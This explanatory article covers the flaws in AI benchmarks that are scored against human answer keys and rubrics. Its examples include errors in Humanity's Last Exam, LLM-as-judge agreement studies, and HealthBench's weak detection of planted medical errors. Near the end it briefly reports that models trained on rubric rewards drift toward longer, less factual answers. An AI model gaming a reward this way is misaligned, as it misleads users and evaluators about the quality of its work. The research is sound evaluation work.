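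Reports have an advantage here because a rater can judge every case. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) therefore treats human labels as independent of the decisions that determine which outcomes are observed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines observed outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. In simulations, this method worked better than the alternatives in all but one kind of case. The method would be risky in an emergency department, where doctors may consistently overlook the same patients, including some who never got an ECG.

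## Answer keys written by people

Most chatbot tests are scored against answers that people wrote, which are less independent of human judgement than the death records in the heart-attack study. If one of those answers is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point. No model can score higher than the people who wrote the answers, because their own answers would score 100%.

The difficulty is greatest with questions that only a few specialists can answer. The best-known collection is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains 2,500 questions. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gathered them from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees.

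### How the organisers chose the questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the organisers chose its questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these and narrow them down to about 6,000, from which organisers and experts picked the final set. Contributors received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

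Every question came with a worked solution, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify it in full. Reviewers focused on whether the question followed the guidelines. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report themselves.

A model "fails" a question whenever its answer differs from the contributor's, so a question with a wrong answer attached is very likely to pass the filter. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had wrong answers. If the models failed nearly all of these, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. The 3% is invented, and many attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but the calculation shows how this kind of filter can multiply a small error rate by about five. The reviewers who came next were not mainly looking for wrong answers.

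### How many answers are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that for the 321 questions without images, research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. An AI agent searched the literature, and human experts helped judge the results.

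One of the disputed questions was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key was oganesson, but people have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

The organisers had made their own estimate before the release. They hired students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, removed or revised the types of question that caused problems, and repeated the exercise with another 200. Students, organisers and question authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for a sample of that size.

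After FutureHouse published its findings, the organisers reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, so the counting rule accounts for much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. The organisers also argue that some answers rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which no literature search can confirm. This defence is fair when an answer lacks published support, but weaker when published evidence contradicts it.

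*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Yale, found faults in at least 86 of 202 questions.

| Who checked | Subject | Share of questions with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | All | 15.4% |
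| Organisers | Biology, chemistry, health | 18% (25% if one objection is enough) |
| FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry | 29% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Physics | 16% |
| Ansari and colleagues | Physics | At least 43% |

The two physics figures differ mainly because Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. For example, a question about metal fatigue requires an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that picks it is marked wrong.

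FutureHouse has published a vetted set of 149 chemistry and biology questions from the exam. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba, covers the whole exam. It passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled the other 689 uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. After the revisions, models' scores rose about a quarter as much on the full test as on the questions whose text or answer had changed, which suggests that those questions make up roughly a quarter of the total.

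Some corrections are debatable. One question was how often a language model should accept guesses made by an identical copy of itself. The original answer was "less than 100%", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently when making the guesses and when checking them. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

### A test that ranks the better model second

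Wrong answers in a key can change how models rank as well as lower their scores. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. A model that answers all 100 correctly scores 90, while a model that is right on the 90 sound questions but repeats eight of the key's ten mistakes scores 98.

| | Perfect model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions answered correctly | 90 | 90 |
| Faulty questions answered correctly | 10 | 2 |
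| Faulty questions answered as in the key | 0 | 8 |
| **Test score** | **90%** | **98%** |
| **True accuracy** | **100%** | **92%** |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order. If the copying model also got seven of the sound questions wrong, it would still lead by 91 to 90, with only 85% of its answers correct.

In general, let w be the share of questions with a wrong key. On those questions, let c be the share on which a model gives the key's wrong answer and b the share on which it gives the true one. Then

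**score − accuracy = w × (c − b)**

If the key's mistakes are typing errors that no model would reproduce, c is close to zero for every model. Scores then fall, but the sound questions still decide the ranking. Mistakes that some models share with the people who wrote the key can distort the ranking. A model may have learned the same misconception from the same textbooks, or its training data may have included the public exam. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect memorised answers, but it does not detect shared misconceptions, because the people who wrote it are likely to hold them too.

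If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores about 85%, so an implausibly high score such as 95% can warn readers that a model is matching wrong answers. The organisers expect models to reach such a limit eventually and have announced a regularly updated version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, for when they do.

Zhai and colleagues list seven models' scores on the exam before and after the corrections. On the full test, every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and the order stayed the same except that the corrections broke a tie. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and moved from third place to first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (20.0% to 50.2%) and Gemini 3 Pro (19.0% to 48.9%). A buyer comparing models on the faulty versions of these questions would have picked a different model, though these models are now old and the differences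 between them are small.

The corrected key might also favour models a little. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find doubtful questions and check the repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. If several models share a misconception, this procedure is more likely to flag a correct answer as doubtful than to confirm it. Alibaba also makes one of the seven models, Qwen3-Max, but that model did not rise in the ranking after the corrections.

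### Checking the disagreements

Researchers can still find out whether a model is more accurate than the people who wrote the answer key by checking only the questions on which the model and the key disagree, as with raters of unequal skill.

Suppose a model disagrees with the answer key on 150 of 1,000 questions, and outside experts find that the model was right on 90, the key on 40 and neither on 20. The model has 50 more correct answers than the key, however many mistakes they share on the other 850 questions. Measuring either one's accuracy would also require checking a sample of those 850.

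Ansari and colleagues ran a similar check in physics. They asked physicists in the relevant fields to review the 98 HLE questions on which the exam's grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, with one physicist assigned to each question. The physicists blamed the question or its key in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. Across six physics tests, the model was at fault in 19 of 308 cases. Some of the rest were failures of simple grading software. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number.

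Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol often answered correctly where the key was wrong. If it did so on more than eight of the 86 faulty questions, it was more accurate than the key. That would not show that it outperforms physicists in general, or the physicists who did the checking. The comparison is only with the contributors' submitted answers, and some questions passed the filter partly because those answers were wrong.

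Dropping the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%. The comparison slightly favours GPT-5.6 Sol because the audit began with that model's failures. It removed faulty questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, but kept any on which it had matched the wrong key, including those Fable 5 had answered correctly. This may account for some of the three-point lead.

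### Agreement with experts

No calculation can determine whether a message of support acknowledges a person's feelings. For judgements like this, researchers often compare a model's answers with those of experts and treat close agreement as success.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The 21 rating questions included how far the supporter gave practical advice. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts small differences less heavily than large ones.

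Over the 21 questions, two experts agreed with each other at a median of 0.58, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts at a median of 0.60. Agreement among experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 and was highest for things a reader can point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77). The model tended to agree more with the experts on questions where they agreed more with each other (correlation 0.67). For crowd workers, this correlation was only 0.17.

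The 0.60 looks slightly better than the 0.58, but the two numbers measure different things. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another in pairs, whereas they compared the model with the median of all three experts, which contains less random error. If kappa behaves like an ordinary correlation, a fourth expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.58 would agree with their average at

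**0.58 / √((1 + 2 × 0.58)/3) ≈ 0.68**

By this rough estimate, the model is somewhat less reliable than a fourth expert would be. The estimate doesn't measure whether the experts are right. Several of the questions ask whether a reply would make the other person feel understood or cared for. As with knee pain, that person is best placed to know, and the experts, crowd workers and models were all outsiders.

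*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test of whether a model may replace human raters. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items that they have all judged. It sets aside one rater at a time and compares that rater's answers and the model's with the answers of the remaining raters. The model passes if its answers match theirs statistically as well as the set-aside raters' answers do, after an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. The test also gives the probability that the model does at least as well as a rater picked at random, so it compares the model with the typical rater, which is the easiest of the three standards for outperforming people.

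Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten data sets. On nine of the sets, at least one combination passed. This count is generous because each set had up to 24 combinations that could pass, but a researcher who needs only one good model can choose it the same way and then confirm the choice on new items.

A model can do well on the test by sharing people's errors as well as their knowledge. If 80% of people wrongly call Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania, two people picked at random give the same answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that makes the same mistake matches a random person 80% of the time, so it looks better than a human rater. A model that answers correctly matches only 20% of the time and would fail a test made up of such questions. Calderon and colleagues also propose versions that compare the model with a single expert or give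 better raters more weight, which help if somebody already knows who the better raters are.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that human labels should not always be preferred when people and models disagree. They took one classification task from each of 14 published studies in political science, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers, all doctoral students, applied the same written rules to the texts without conferring.

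All the models except an older, weaker one agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often. The models tended to disagree with one another about the same texts that divided the researchers. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose both among people and between people and capable models. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and suggest using disagreement between models to find the cases that people should review.

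GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped write the rules from the published articles, which may have made the rules easier for models to follow. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with the original, more detailed rules from three papers.

The result is a good reason not to count every disagreement with a human label as the model's mistake. But if people and models misread a case in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer, so the proposed review also needs a random sample of cases where they agree.

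### Written criteria for medical answers

Long medical answers rarely match the wording of an answer key. HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, instead uses criteria that 262 physicians wrote for judging answers to 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might award points for advising a patient to call an ambulance, or deduct points for recommending an unsafe drug. A language model checks the answer against each criterion separately, and the points add up to a score.

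The reliability of a test with criteria written by physicians depends partly on how much physicians agree. HLE's organisers cite HealthBench as evidence that expert physicians often disagree on complex health topics. When physicians disagree, a criterion may record only one physician's view of good care.

OpenAI also asked physicians to improve on its models' answers. They improved on answers from autumn 2024 models, but on average not on those from April 2025 models, the newest at the time. This does not necessarily mean that the models had caught up with the physicians, because OpenAI measured improvement by HealthBench score, and correcting a wrong dose would not have raised the score if no criterion mentioned the dose.

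In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind and found them common enough to matter. They copied a model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had a second model insert one error into each copy, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. The second model did not see the criteria, so it could not aim for gaps in them.

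Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, with two clinicians assigned to each pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or the treatment. The two reviewers of a pair agreed 69% of the time. They disagreed most over errors such as overconfidence, which may change how much a patient trusts the advice but not the advice itself.

The most common result was a tie between the original answer and the damaged copy. Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. A perfect test would get 1 and a coin toss would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, which is about what a test would get if 60% of pairs tied, the original won 30% and the damaged copy won 10%.

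The original won most of the time for only 3 of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and treatment thresholds were among the errors that HealthBench detected worst, although clinicians largely agreed that these could change a patient's care. In one example from the paper, a hundredfold overdose left the score practically unchanged.

The criteria worked best when they named the fact that the error had altered. A physician can foresee that a model might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital and write a criterion for that, but nobody can list every wrong number that might appear in an answer. HealthBench Professional, a newer test, has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench, and it did hardly better than chance.

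These gaps also affect training, because some developers now use scores from written criteria as rewards. A model trained this way is not penalised for errors that the criteria leave out. If longer answers tend to satisfy more criteria, training will favour them even when some of the added material is false. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the answers of models trained on such rewards became more complete but less factual.

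Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each known type of error, caught 91% of the invented studies and 62% of the wrong treatments, but the grader also rejected genuine studies, especially those too recent for it to recognize. The second was to split each answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each one. In 380 pairs that HealthBench had scored as ties, this method flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been false. A clinician would have to look up each one to find out.
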